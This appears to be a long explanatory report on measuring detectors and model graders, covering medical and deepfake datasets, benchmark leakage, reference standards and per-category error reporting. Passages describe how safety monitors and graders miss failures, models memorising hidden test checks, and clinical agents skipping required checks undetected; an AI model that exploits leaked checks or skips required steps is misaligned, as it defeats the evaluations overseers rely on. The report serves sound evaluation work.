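The same mistake is easy to make with text. Suppose an evaluator tests a monitor for harmful requests, taking the harmful examples from a forum where people share ways to trick chatbots and the harmless ones from customer-service chats. The forum prompts are long and full of role-play. A monitor that flags long role-play would score well on this test, but it would also flag harmless role-play from novelists.

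### Skin images from atlases and from clinics

Fitzpatrick17k, a dermatology dataset released in 2021, illustrates the drawbacks of scraping test items. It holds 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions, scraped from two online atlases and labeled by skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the lightest to the darkest skin. Its diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy. Two dermatologists reviewed 504 of the images for the dataset's creators and judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labeled condition and 3.4% were mislabeled.

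Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, searched all of Fitzpatrick17k for duplicates. Software flagged 1,425 pairs of images as extremely similar, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as duplicates. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs the two images had different diagnoses, and in 199 their skin types were more than one step apart, so at least one label in nearly all of those pairs must be wrong. They also found plants, rodents and poultry among the supposed skin images. *GIST* (2023) reports images whose label in the dataset differs from the one on the website they came from. Fitzpatrick17k also had no held-out test set, and its creators chose the best version of each network using the same images on which they reported its accuracy.

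Researchers still use the set, usually after cleaning it. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) started from the 11,394 images, out of 16,577, that remained after the duplicate search. In the part of the set with detailed annotations, removing duplicates cut the images of light skin by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, and those of dark skin by 43%, from 424 to 242. The smallest group lost the largest share of its images, so an evaluator who counts cases before removing duplicates may badly overestimate how many there are in a rare category.

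Test sets can also contain repeats when nothing was scraped. HAM10000, a well-documented clinical dataset, has 10,015 images of only 7,470 skin lesions because doctors photographed some lesions several times. DermaMNIST, a benchmark made from tiny versions of these images, was split by image rather than by lesion, so 641 lesions ended up in both the training and test sets. Fixing such a leak can raise the score. When Abhishek and colleagues moved the repeated lesions into the training set, one network's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, perhaps because the lesions left in the test set were easier.

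Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, built the Diverse Dermatology Images set (DDI) from clinic records. They searched ten years of pathology reports at Stanford for biopsied lesions on dark skin. They matched each one with a lesion on light skin that had the same diagnosis where possible, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three years. All the diagnoses came from biopsies. This method limited the size of the set, which had 440 images in its first version and 656 in its final one.

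Three published or rebuilt classifiers that labeled lesions benign or malignant did far worse on the first version than on their own test sets.

| Classifier | AUC on its own test set | AUC on DDI | AUC on DDI, common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

At its original threshold, the HAM10000 network detected 4% of the malignant lesions, compared with 68% on its own test set. DeepDerm detected 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Uncommon diseases explain only part of the drop (see the last column).

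Selection also explains some of it. Doctors rarely biopsy a benign spot unless it looks suspicious, so nearly every benign case in DDI resembles a malignant one. DDI is therefore a good test of whether a classifier can help with doubtful lesions, but it gives a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary moles. The journal version of the study, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), adds that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases, and that further training on DDI images closed the classifiers' performance gap between light and dark skin.

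More recent work puts more weight on which diseases a test set contains. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class. A network trained on skin cancers scored 0.62 on its familiar categories and 0.21 on everyday conditions such as eczema and infections, where guessing would score about 0.14. The gap between skin types on DDI was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and no group was consistently worst. But with only 55 to 77 test images per group, the study could easily have missed a real and consistent gap. The everyday conditions came from SCIN, a collection of photographs taken by patients. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on the same collection. Measured by agreement with other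 dermatologists, the models did as well as a single dermatologist or slightly worse. The sharp falls of 2021 are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do with a skin photograph.

### Fakes that circulated online

Deepfake researchers used to make most of their test cases themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses items that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Some flagged items turned out to be real, and these became the harmless cases. The real items therefore came through the same channels as the fakes and resembled them, as step 5 requires.

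They ran three openly available detectors for each medium and also tested commercial ones. The AUC figures below are averages over the three open detectors.

| Medium | AUC on the detectors' original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Accuracy of the best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for the three video detectors imply about 41%. Either way, the open detectors performed close to chance. The commercial result for audio is probably too good, because the labelling team sometimes consulted commercial detectors when it could not label a recording by other means.

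Users mostly submitted items that they could not judge themselves, so the set is harder than a typical sample of fakes. But difficulty is unlikely to be the only reason detectors do badly. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 new fakes with recent generators, so users had not selected them, and fewer than half of the detectors tested reached an AUC above 0.60. The age of the fakes used to set a detector's threshold also matters. Von Stryk and Keuper set each threshold where the false positive and false negative rates were equal. With thresholds set on older fakes, several detectors flagged at most 11% of the genuine phone photographs, and one, UnivFD, flagged 0.2%. With thresholds set on modern AI images, the same detectors flagged 17% to 91%, and UnivFD flagged 39.1%.

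Chandra and colleagues retrained the open image detectors on part of their collection and reached accuracies of 61% to 69%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, later chose the training settings for one of these approaches more carefully and reached 81%, about level with the best commercial detector.

These results are also the best argument for scraping. The detectors had near-perfect scores on invented cases, but the found cases showed that those scores meant little. Found items contain details that an inventor might leave out. Among the retrained audio detectors, background music raised the share of missed fakes by about 26%, and people who make fakes often add music. Scraped collections also include categories that careful ones omit. HAM10000 has seven diagnostic labels, which cover 95% of the pigmented lesions seen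 in clinics, and the rare diseases are in the other 5%. Fitzpatrick17k has 114 conditions. For some, a dubious picture from an atlas may be the only one available, but if someone checks the label, it can still show that a classifier has never learned the disease.

### Test items in the training data

Model developers can scrape anything that evaluators can. Test questions reach the training data of language models when developers collect web pages that contain the benchmark's files, blog posts that explain the answers, or training exercises modelled on the questions (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026). Some developers also include test questions on purpose. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases, partial solutions and forum discussions remain (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026).

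*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually direct test for leaked benchmark items. The experimenters showed four public models a few solved questions from a benchmark, asked one more, and let each model keep writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model then wrote out the full question and the reference answer word for word, although neither had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the experimenters recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE's fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. The lower score doesn't measure ERNIE's true ability exactly, since the model might have solved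 some leaked problems without relying on memorized answers, and the strict matching rule misses paraphrased leaks.

The hidden part of a test can also leak. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden checks require each voice to stay within a range that the instructions don't mention. When the experimenters asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules like these on 9 of 63 tasks, according to an automatic judge, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

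Another check is to make small changes to familiar items. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time with the originals and 68.0% when the requirements or starting code were altered. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks were harder, so a fair comparison also needs models that are unlikely to have seen the originals.

Leaked test items matter less for choosing between models than for measuring how often a model fails. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original and paraphrased questions across 47 public models and found that leaks mostly raised all the models' scores by similar amounts, with rare and detectable exceptions. ERNIE looks like one of the exceptions. Similar increases leave the ranking intact but make each model's measured failure rate too low. For example, a chatbot that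 saw a published list of trick prompts during training might refuse every one of them and still comply with a new one.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a review of 55 studies, which found that no method for detecting leaks works reliably across all kinds of leak and model. Secrecy helps, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access may enter training data indirectly, for instance when a new model learns from an older one's outputs. The safest held-out items are therefore ones that evaluators collected after the model's training ended and have not yet run on anyone else's servers. Rare categories will usually have the fewest such items because new examples take longer to collect.

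## How is it settled whether an item really is a failure?

Before evaluators can count errors, they have to decide which test cases really are failures. The procedure they use to decide is called the reference standard. In medicine it is usually slower or more invasive than the test being studied. For example, a pathologist examines a tissue sample, doctors follow a patient for a year to see whether the disease appears, or a panel of specialists reads the same image. But doctors mainly take biopsies from patients they already suspect have the disease, follow-up can miss a disease that causes no symptoms, and a whole panel can make the same mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration asks developers of image classifiers to document how they determined the true status of each case.

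Evaluators can check a few kinds of AI failure against a record, such as a log that shows whether a chatbot ran the search it described. Most kinds have no such record, so evaluators rely on people to apply written criteria. People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so a model usually grades the full set by the same criteria, and evaluators compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

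### When the experts disagree

Human verdicts are also uncertain. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging replies about mental health agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Two physicians grading medical answers for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. If two doctors agree three times in four, a grader that agrees with one of them equally often may be about as good as a second doctor. *JHealthBench-L* therefore judged candidate graders against the physicians' agreement with each other, and fixed the rule for choosing a grader before seeing the results.

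Experts' disagreements are commonly settled by adjudication, in which another expert decides the disputed cases. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged a model's replies to 159 questions without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The researchers would accept the grader if it scored at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians, or if its margin of error included the physicians' average. This standard is lenient with only three physicians.

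Evaluators should also publish how often raters agreed before adjudication, but the plain percentage is misleading when failures are rare. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people labeled 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but in 64 of those both had found nothing wrong. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed.

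Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Here chance would give 74%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) recommends also reporting how far raters agree on the positive cases for each label. For the ordering agent, that figure is 2 × 8 / (15 + 9), or 67%.

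### Why rare categories get worse labels

People miss more failures when failures are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. Specialists had already decided the right answers. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even after practice with feedback.

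Majority voting made this worse. If each of three voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Specialists would presumably miss fewer cells than students, but researchers have found the same tendency in radiology and airport baggage screening.

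Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform, which mixes images with known answers into the work to give labellers feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. Labellers missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for probabilities instead of yes/no answers also helped, as did correcting the pooled probabilities for the crowd's tendency to underestimate rare cases. Evaluators can use these methods for rare kinds of chatbot failure, but they should watch for false alarms, which people raise more often when positives are common.

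Unclear definitions cause a different kind of error. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026), two people sorted 300 model answers into six categories and disagreed on 21. All 21 were borderline cases between sound reasoning and a correct answer with steps missing. More practice would not remove such disagreements unless the criteria stated how many steps an answer must show.

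Written criteria seem to help. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked two models to rate how serious it would be to leave various facts out of a medical note. Kappa was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. The two comparisons used different models and partly different facts, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain.

### Failures that nobody checks

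Checking takes a lot of work, so evaluators are tempted to check only what the detector flagged. Missed failures are then left out of the count and sensitivity looks too high, a problem called verification bias. With the exercise stress test for heart disease, for example, patients usually have their arteries imaged only if they test positive. Specificity then comes out too low, because most of the healthy patients who get the imaging are those whom the stress test wrongly flagged. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

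Using a weaker reference standard for negative results causes a similar problem. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray of the lung arteries. For the other 74, the researchers took a year without signs of a clot as proof that there had been none, so a scan that missed a small clot would have been counted as correct if the clot healed by itself.

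The number of failures a grader misses can be estimated by checking a random sample of the cases it didn't flag and applying the sample's failure rate to the rest. Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of 100,000 chatbot replies. People read all 1,000 and find that 500 are real failures. They also read 2,000 randomly chosen replies from the 99,000 that the grader passed, and find 4 failures. At that rate, the grader missed about 198 failures in total.

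| Replies | Number | Read by people | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 198 |

Each unflagged reply in the sample represents 49.5 unflagged replies, so the 4 failures found there represent about 198 failures. Sensitivity is therefore 500 out of 698 failures, or about 72%. Without the sample, it would have appeared to be 100%.

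*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains this calculation, known in medicine as the Begg–Greenes method. The method is imprecise when the sample contains few missed failures, a problem described in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Finding 4 failures in 2,000 replies, for example, is compatible with about 54 to 507 missed failures, and so with a sensitivity between 50% and 90%. Evaluators can narrow the range by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among replies the grader nearly flagged, provided they give those replies proportionally less weight.

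Weights also matter when an evaluator checks equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people reviewed 100 replies that a model grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They disagreed with the grader on 14, and 13 of those were harmful replies it had called safe. The paper concludes that its rates of harmful replies are mild underestimates, but the size of the underestimate depends on the share of all replies the grader called safe. If that share was half, a measured rate of 50% would mean a true rate of about 56%. If it was 90%, a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 22%, because 13% of the replies called safe would be harmful and there would be far more of them.

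Rechecking answers can also favour one model over another. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, used an automatic scorer on maths answers, and it put two DeepSeek models 7.9 points behind three Qwen models. After a panel of three language models rechecked some of the answers the scorer had rejected, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The panel had rechecked 93% of DeepSeek's rejected answers but only 31% of Qwen's. Most of the unchecked Qwen answers had run out of space before giving a result, so much of the change may be genuine. But the panel rechecked none of the answers the scorer had accepted, from either group.

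### A cancer registry's false negatives

Even when every case has a label, the label may be wrong. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that reads pathology reports for the Kentucky Cancer Registry and picks out the ones the registry must record. Measured against the registry's labels, the program made 478 false negatives and 25,448 false positives on about 418,000 reports. About half of the labels came from an earlier program that had marked the reports as non-reportable, and no person had checked them. A single staff member had usually sorted each of the other reports quickly, erring on the side of keeping reports of possible cancer.

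Hands and colleagues read 30 of the 478 false negatives and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. Some of the reports plainly stated there was no malignancy, so the program was right and the label wrong. The other four were real misses, all of rare conditions, including an unusual head and neck cancer. If the 30 are typical, only about 64 of the 478 were real misses, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 18 to 147. The program's measured miss rate was also highest for cancers that are rare in the data, such as those of the tongue and gum, while for breast cancer it was one in 10,000.

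They also read 30 of the false positives, and nine contained clearly reportable findings. Four were cancers at common sites, three were a non-malignant condition of the womb lining that the registry records, and two were rare cancers.

The researchers knew that the program and the label disagreed on these 60 reports, which may have influenced their reading. They also ran a blinded audit of 600 reports, half of them labelled reportable. Two registry staff read each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The audit overturned 62 of the 300 reportable labels but only one of the 300 non-reportable ones.

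The program had agreed with the wrong label on 61 of those 62 reports, so the test counted them as correct detections. If the same share holds for all 154,580 reports labelled reportable, the program raised about 31,000 uncounted unnecessary flags, more than the 25,448 in the official total. Reading only the program's apparent errors could not have found them.

The reports that the earlier program rejected could contain missed cancers in the same way. None of the 243 included in the audit was reportable, but that result is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.2%, or some 2,600 reports in the whole test set.

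### Which failures model graders miss

Model graders' errors also depend on the kind of failure. Fox and colleagues tested them on medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a grader scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight grader designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes didn't solve the problem.

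Listing the facts in the conversation and checking each one against the note helped. The better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to model graders.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also fail by omission. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them but passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A rule-based program caught 71% of the planted faults, a majority vote of several model graders caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Agents also skipped checks in ordinary runs, without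 planted faults. Among 587 such runs that the benchmark's grader had passed, the rule-based program flagged nine in which the agent rightly ordered nothing but never looked up the result that justified the decision.

What the grader sees also matters. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared fixed rules, a model that judged only the outcome of a run, and a model that judged every step.

| Planted fault | Fixed rules | Model judging the outcome | Model judging each step |
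|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Invented input to a tool | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped a required check | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Ignored a tool's result | 100% | 76% | 100% |

The perfect scores probably flatter the step-by-step model, since planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones.

Some categories are difficult because graders disagree about what counts as a failure. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same replies to six graders, mostly small or older models. The graders were fairly consistent about violence but not about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give any, and the others mostly disagreed. More accurate graders would not resolve this,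 because the evaluator has to decide whether such advice is a failure.

In Oladri and colleagues' tests, two model graders agreed least on some rare categories. They agreed on 90.3% of the sound answers but on none of the 36 answers in which a single early error spread through the rest of the reasoning. The two human labellers had agreed perfectly on that category. The main grader was Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, so newer ones may do better.

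A grader can also detect a failure but have no suitable category for it. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose company used a model grader with three criteria: understanding the customer, brand voice and personalisation. The grader flagged a problem with the shopping cart or order confirmation in 114 of 220 conversations, and filed it under brand voice in 113 of them. The automatic check that could block a release did not use these scores, and it passed all 220 conversations. This is one company's system, but any grader with a fixed list of categories could misfile failures in the same way.

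### Graders that make the same mistakes

Using several graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to fail on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

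effective number = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

Three graders with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) similarly found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all graders agree that a reply is harmless, they may share a blind spot, so the random sample of unflagged cases should include replies that every grader passed.

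A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it is testing, in which case it marks wrong answers as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. This is a concern for OpenAI's simulations, in which one OpenAI model graded another. However, in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader was no more lenient towards a model from its own developer than towards the other three. As a sensible precaution, JHealthBench-L also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader comes from the same developer as the model. The comparison with human labels is still necessary, because graders from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

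### Correcting an observed rate

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, they can correct the rate that it reports. A grader flags real failures at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and harmless cases at a rate of one minus its specificity:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

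true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the failure rate observed by a model grader for the grader's false positives and false negatives, estimating both error rates from human-labelled cases. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1% of replies. The true rate is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.56%, and about half of the flags are false. If the grader flags 0.5% of replies, the estimate is zero, because a chatbot that never failed would be flagged just as often. An observed rate close to the grader's false positive rate therefore gives almost no information about how often the chatbot fails.

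The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of specificity. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless replies, giving an estimated specificity of 99.5%. Its real false positive rate could then plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.16%, so an observed failure rate of 1% is compatible with a true failure rate from zero to about 0.9%. With fewer labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In the study of recommenders, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated specificity at 96.8% from 94 cases and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was under 3.2%.

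Many chatbot failures are far rarer than that. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, even a grader with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about ten messages without these signs for every message that has them.

The error rates must also be measured on the category in question. The outcome-only model in *trajectory-judge* caught 34% of wrong tool choices and 76% of ignored results. If it flagged 1% of runs for each fault, with 99.5% specificity for both, the true rates would be about 1.5% for wrong tool choices and 0.7% for ignored results.

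A grader's error rates, measured on one model's answers, may not hold for another model's, even if the evaluator keeps the grader fixed, as OpenAI does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same grader mark two models' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Small mistakes in this number can become large errors in the result. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better model look clearly worse.

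Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ performed better in simulations. It starts with the failure rate that people found in a sample of the model's own outputs, then adjusts it according to how much the grader's failure rate on all the outputs differs from the grader's rate on that sample. This takes more work, because people have to label a new sample for each model.

No formula can recover failures that a grader never flags. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic check flagged none, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate was zero or below. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

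## How should false positives and false negatives be reported for each category?

The same error counts can give very different summary figures. The invented detector caught 278 of 300 failures, a pooled sensitivity of 92.7%. The plain average of its sensitivities in categories A to E (98%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40%) is 73.6%, and its sensitivity in the worst category, E, is 40%.

### Pooled, average and worst-category rates

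The pooled rate estimates the share of failures the detector would catch if the five categories occurred in real use in the same proportions as in the test. They rarely do, because the proportions in a test set mostly reflect how easy each kind of failure was to find. The average gives every category the same weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows the real proportions, but it makes the average sensitive to single cases in small categories. One more missed case of E would lower it by 4 points, compared with 0.1 points for A. The worst-category rate matters most to people who mainly encounter that category, such as patients with a rare cancer.

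The worst measured sensitivity also tends to be lower than the true sensitivity for that category, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose the detector caught 90% of failures in every category. With only 10 cases of D and 5 of E, there would still be a 57% chance of measuring a sensitivity of 80% or less in at least one of them. The worst rate should therefore be reported with its number of cases.

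Pooling doesn't make sense when the failures differ a lot in seriousness. Suppose category A is insults and category E is instructions for making a weapon. A developer could raise the pooled detection rate with a change that catches two more insults but misses one more set of weapon instructions, and that change would not make the detector safer.

An evaluator who needs a single figure can weight each category by the harm it does. At one failure per 1,000 cases, with the categories in their test proportions, the detector would miss about seven failures in 100,000 cases, about one of them in E. If a missed E does 50 times as much harm as any other miss, that one case accounts for about 89% of the harm. The total depends heavily on the weight of 50, which someone has to choose and defend, so the report should list the weights next to the total.

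### Harmless cases need strata too

The detector wrongly flagged 20 of the 1,000 harmless cases in the test, and those cases were not all alike. Suppose that 900 were ordinary, of which it flagged 3 (0.33%), and 100 were lookalikes, of which it flagged 17 (17%). The overall false positive rate of 2% then holds in real use only if a tenth of harmless traffic consists of lookalikes. If lookalikes make up 1% of it, the rate is:

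0.99 × 0.33% + 0.01 × 17% = 0.5%

If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms per 100,000 cases instead of 2,000, and its precision would be about 16% instead of 4%.

Lookalikes, the harmless cases that resemble failures, can vary as much as failures do. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Some of its harmless cases contain a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves, and others contain swearing for emphasis. The four models tested at the time were right on about 18% to 40% of the harmless slurs but handled the harmless swearing almost perfectly. An evaluator who put both kinds into one "lookalike" stratum would have reported a middling rate that was far from the actual rate for either kind.

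False positives are harder to report by failure category than false negatives, because a harmless case does not belong to any failure category. If the detector names a category when it raises an alarm, the evaluator can assign the false positive to that category. This helps the people who review the alarms, who want to know how often an alarm marked "weapons" is real. The method doesn't work for a detector that outputs only yes or no. It can also confuse putting a defect in the wrong category with failing to detect it. The grader that filed problems with a shopping cart under "brand voice" had found real defects, but a strict count by category would record a false positive for brand voice and a false negative for the correct category.

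Alternatively, evaluators can assign each false positive to the failure category it resembles. They collect harmless cases that resemble each category, such as a thriller scene for violence or a toxicology question for poisoning, and report how many the detector flagged. This works for any detector, but it leaves out harmless cases that resemble no listed category, such as the three ordinary cases the detector flagged. Evaluators can use both methods if the detector names categories, as long as they don't add the results together.

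The two methods use different denominators, so they can give quite different impressions. Suppose each category has 20 of the 100 lookalikes, and the detector flagged 1 of A's, 1 of B's, 2 of C's, 3 of D's and 10 of E's. The ten flags on E's lookalikes are 1% of all harmless cases in the test but 50% of E's lookalikes. The detector caught 40% of the real E failures, so on these counts it was no better than chance at telling E from harmless cases that resemble it. A reader could not have learned this from the pooled sensitivity or the 1% rate.

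### One threshold or one per category

A detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Developers can bring any detector that produces a score close to that figure by lowering its threshold, but this also produces more false positives. Sensitivity is therefore informative only when reported with the false positive rate. To compare two detectors, the evaluator must set both to the same false positive rate on the same harmless cases, or show the whole ROC curve for each.

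Using one threshold for all categories is the simplest arrangement, and setting it takes few cases. But a network trained on thousands of examples of A and a handful of E will usually give E failures lower scores, so a threshold that suits A misses many cases of E.

A separate threshold for each category can correct this, and it lets the developer take account of how costly each error is. If the score is a well-calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are real failures, the cheapest rule is to flag a case when:

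probability of failure > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The detector should flag cases with a probability of at least 20% if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and at least 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes small classifiers that detect risky biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic accepts false positives on legitimate work because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It has similar classifiers for cybersecurity.

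Separate thresholds also create problems. False alarms add up across categories. If each of 20 categories has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the alarms fall on different cases, the detector flags 2% of harmless traffic. A rare category also has few cases from which to choose a threshold. With five cases of E, an evaluator could easily find a threshold that catches all five, but that 100% detection rate would be weak evidence of how well the threshold works on new cases. The evaluator needs to choose thresholds on one set of cases and report results on another.

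A single cut-off can also make categories look more comparable than they are. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a grader score each test transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of several internal states, and it reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. A 6 means that the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice the model makes, according to the definition quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). For awareness of being tested, the share was 43%. A written definition is better than a bare number, but the grader may still apply it more strictly to one state than to another, so its errors need checking for each state.

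### Weighting an enriched test set back to real proportions

The calculation with 1% lookalikes is a simple case of reweighting. Each test case stands for a certain number of real ones:

weight of a test case = real cases in its stratum / test cases in its stratum

The evaluator adds up the weights of the flagged cases instead of counting them:

precision = weight of true positives / (weight of true positives + weight of false positives)

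The invented example assumes that 100,000 real cases include 100 failures, about 1,000 lookalikes and about 98,900 ordinary harmless cases. Each of the 300 test failures therefore has a weight of a third, each of the 100 lookalikes a weight of about 10, and each of the 900 ordinary cases a weight of about 110. The three false positives among ordinary cases count as about 330 false alarms, while the 17 among lookalikes count as only about 170. One more false positive among the ordinary cases would have lowered the estimated precision from 16% to 13%.

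The method assumes that the test cases in each stratum resemble the real ones. Weighting cannot correct the error if five invented examples of E differ from the E failures that occur in use, and it cannot account for a kind of harmless case that is missing from the test.

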